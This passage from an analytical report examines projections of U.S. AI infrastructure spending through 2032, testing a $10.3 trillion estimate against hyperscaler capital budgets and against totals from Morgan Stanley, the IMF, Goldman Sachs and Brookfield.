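Some less prominent assumptions affect the total more than the price of a grid connection does. Leaving out early work on projects that open after 2032 lowers the total by up to $1.5 trillion, with no change to the data centers that open in the period. The reduction could be closer to $0.7 trillion to $0.9 trillion, which is around what the paper seems to include for this work. Each percentage point on the escalator, the yearly rise in costs, changes the total by nearly $0.5 trillion, and the evidence for 4 percent comes mostly from one change of chip generation.

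### Inputs that move together

The rows can't simply be added, because changes in price and quantity multiply. They are also unlikely to happen separately.

McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that the U.S. power sector is likely to face a short-term shortfall. If that shortfall cut construction by 20 percent, the projected total would fall from $10.3 trillion to $8.2 trillion. If it also doubled the cost of power infrastructure for the remaining projects, the total would be $8.7 trillion, still $1.6 trillion below the original projection.

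But developers who are short of power can still spend more on each gigawatt. They can buy more efficient racks at a higher price, or use Nvidia's software to fit up to 40 percent more racks on the same connection, which would raise the cost of a gigawatt to about $50 billion. If they did that everywhere, a 20 percent cut in capacity would leave the total at about $10.0 trillion. Few will manage the full 40 percent, but skeptics who assume a fixed cost per gigawatt may still overstate how much a cut in capacity would reduce spending.

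If customers wanted less computing, developers would cancel projects and chipmakers would have to lower their prices, both of which would reduce the total. Combining BNEF's lower capacity with a 20 percent cut in equipment prices gives about $5.4 trillion, a little over half the published total. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh himself told reporters that "sooner or later" there would be oversupply and prices would collapse, as in every real estate cycle. He probably meant rents, and he gave no date. A collapse in 2030 would remove the years with the highest spending on the steady-growth path.

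Strong demand would raise the total. It would reach about $12.8 trillion if 20 GW more capacity were built by 2032, later projects increased to match, and equipment cost 20 percent more. High chip prices would then result from the boom and do little to restrain it.

Cheaper chips may not lower total spending, because customers may respond by building more capacity, which is known as the rebound effect. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that falling computing costs will drive more construction. The reduction in the equipment row assumes that the number of gigawatts stays fixed, so it is best read as the effect of a discount before customers respond to it.

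Interest rates do not appear in the table because the projection has no step that connects them to construction. Brown quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as telling reporters that developers are "so gung-ho" that recent rate increases would not deter much building. Meta's behavior at Hyperion fits this view. The company went ahead with outside financing that, by the September paper's estimate, cost the project at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta's own borrowing would have, or over $5 billion across the life of the deal. But Meta is very rich, and its willingness to pay for flexibility is weaker evidence of how the independent developers who hold most of the new projects would respond to higher rates.

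### The hyperscalers' spending record

The capital budgets of the five hyperscalers are a check on the whole path. They rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, or 34 percent a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects just over $800 billion for 2026, an increase of 93 percent. Both growth rates are calculated from his figures.

According to a discussion of AI data published by the Federal Reserve (2026), hyperscaler capital expenditure is one of the main proxies for AI infrastructure spending, but such sources have problems of attribution and scope. The expenditure covers data center structures, land, servers and networking equipment. Three corrections would make hyperscalers' budgets more comparable with the projection.

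Some of the money is not for AI computing. In a June 2026 report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 84 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's $800.5 billion. The ratio is rough because the two estimates date from different months and may cover different companies.

The companies also build abroad, so the table below applies the 64 percent American share from BNEF's chip scenario to the hyperscalers. American companies may well build more than that at home, which would make the result too low.

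The five budgets leave out spending by other builders, such as xAI, CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Outside investors also own many of the buildings that hyperscalers rent. At Hyperion, for example, Meta sold 80 percent of the equity to an outside investor. The table assumes that the five smaller companies' spending grows as fast as the hyperscalers', and that outside developers pay for half of the buildings and power infrastructure on the steady-growth path.

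| | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 416 | 801 |
| Less spending on things other than AI computing | −68 | −131 |
| Less spending abroad | −125 | −241 |
| Plus five smaller AI companies | +38 | +73 |
| Plus outside developers' buildings | +80 | +106 |
| Estimated U.S. AI infrastructure spending | 341 | 608 |
| Steady-growth path | 398 | 526 |
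| Early-jump path | 471 | 649 |

The estimate for the two years together is $0.95 trillion, compared with $0.92 trillion on the steady-growth path and $1.12 trillion on the early-jump path. It is close to the steady-growth total partly because its figure for outside developers comes from that path. Without that figure, the estimate would be $0.76 trillion, below both paths.

Two other figures for 2026 don't depend on the path. Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $0.58 trillion. Carnegie puts worldwide data center spending at almost $1 trillion, and a 64 percent U.S. share of that would be about $0.64 trillion. American spending of around $0.6 trillion in 2026 therefore looks well supported, and that is enough to keep the projection on course so far.

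The estimate for 2025 is lower than either path, most likely because both paths assume a price of $41 billion for every gigawatt that opened that year. That price is probably too high, since some of those data centers hold ordinary servers or older chips. If that mix continues, the central case overstates spending in later years too.

### What developers would still have to spend

If developers have spent about $0.95 trillion by the end of 2026, they would have to spend another $9.35 trillion from 2027 through 2032 to reach $10.3 trillion. That averages $1.56 trillion a year, about 2.6 times the estimated spending for 2026. The October total of nearly $9 trillion would require about $1.3 trillion a year. Both averages are reconstructions.

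For spending to total $10.3 trillion at a constant growth rate, it would have to rise about 28 percent a year, reaching $2.6 trillion in 2032. The hyperscalers' spending grew faster than that between 2020 and 2025, but their yearly budgets rose by only $319 billion over the whole period. On this path, builders would add almost $600 billion in 2032 alone.

The outlook for 2027 is consistent with that growth rate. Wachter and Wachter estimate, without formal guidance, that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion that year, which would be 36 percent more than in 2026. One year of such growth is weak evidence for the steady-growth path, because the largest increases on that path come after 2029, and no company's guidance extends that far.

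Spending could also stop growing. If it stayed at $0.6 trillion a year from 2026 on, the eight-year total would be $4.6 trillion. If it rose by 36 percent in 2027 and then stayed level, the total would be about $5.9 trillion. Greenstein considers half of the projected spending plausible. Half of the September total falls between these two cases, so spending could reach it by leveling off near its present size.

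### Other published totals

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh published his first total, $8.2 trillion for the United States alone. He called it "broadly consistent with industry projections" that put worldwide investment in the trillions. That description is loose, because several well-known worldwide totals are smaller than his U.S. figure.

They also cover different years. The table below converts each one to American spending, using BNEF's figure of 64 percent for the American share, and compares it with the reconstructed paths for the same period. The conversions are also reconstructions, and would be about a sixth higher if the American share were 75 percent.

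| Estimate | Published total | Period | U.S. part ($ trillion) | Reconstructed paths ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $2.9 trillion | 2025–2028 | 1.9 | 2.5–3.6 |
| IMF | $6.7 trillion | To 2030 | 4.3 | 5.4–6.3 |
| Range cited by Goldman Sachs | $4–8 trillion | Five years | 2.6–5.1 | 5.0–5.8 |
| Goldman Sachs baseline | About $7.1 trillion | 2026–2031 | 4.5 | 7.1–7.3 |
| Brookfield | Over $7 trillion | Ten years | 3.6 over eight years | 9.2–10.2 |

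Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion estimate dates from 2025. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh described it as the investment needed to meet the hyperscalers' additional computing needs, with more than half coming from outside capital. The estimate presumably covers every country where the hyperscalers build. If it covered only the United States, it would fall between the two paths and would not conflict with them.

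The hyperscalers have also been spending faster than the bank expected. If 84 percent of their budgets goes to AI, they would use about $1.9 trillion of the $2.9 trillion from 2025 through 2027, based partly on an estimate for 2027. That would leave $1.0 trillion for 2028, barely more than they would spend in 2027, with nothing set aside for other builders.

The $6.7 trillion appears in a March 2026 International Monetary Fund article (IMF, 2026) as the capital that data centers worldwide may require by 2030, and it matches a 2025 McKinsey estimate. The converted figure is about a fifth below the steady-growth path and a third below the early-jump path. An American share of 80 percent would close the gap with the steady-growth path, so the estimate is compatible with the first six years of Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, but it does not support the steep climb in 2031 and 2032.

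Goldman Sachs cites the range of $4 trillion to $8 trillion from market commentary but does not adopt it. If this five-year range covers worldwide spending from 2026 through 2030, as assumed here, only its upper end reaches the steady-growth path. The bank's own baseline rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion, apparently in 2031. The table's total is based on a straight line between those amounts and is more than a third below either path. This is the most serious disagreement in the table because, unlike the estimates made in 2025, the bank's baseline already accounts for the surge in 2026 budgets.

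The widest gap is with *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025), by the investment firm Brookfield, which describes an opportunity of over $7 trillion in the next decade. Quartz's *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says* confirms that the amount is worldwide. Brookfield's categories are broader than Van Nieuwerburgh's because they include baseload power as well as transmission, but the spending mix is almost the same. Data center development takes $2 trillion (29 percent) and power and transmission take $0.5 trillion (7 percent), compared with 27 and 5 percent at the 200 MW campus. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how much companies will build.

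Brookfield's total now looks too low. It averages $0.7 trillion a year worldwide, and Carnegie estimates that companies and governments are already spending almost $1 trillion in 2026. For Brookfield to be right, spending would have to fall soon and stay lower for years. That could happen, but Brookfield was describing a long expansion, so its total is better read as an outdated early estimate than as a forecast of a bust.
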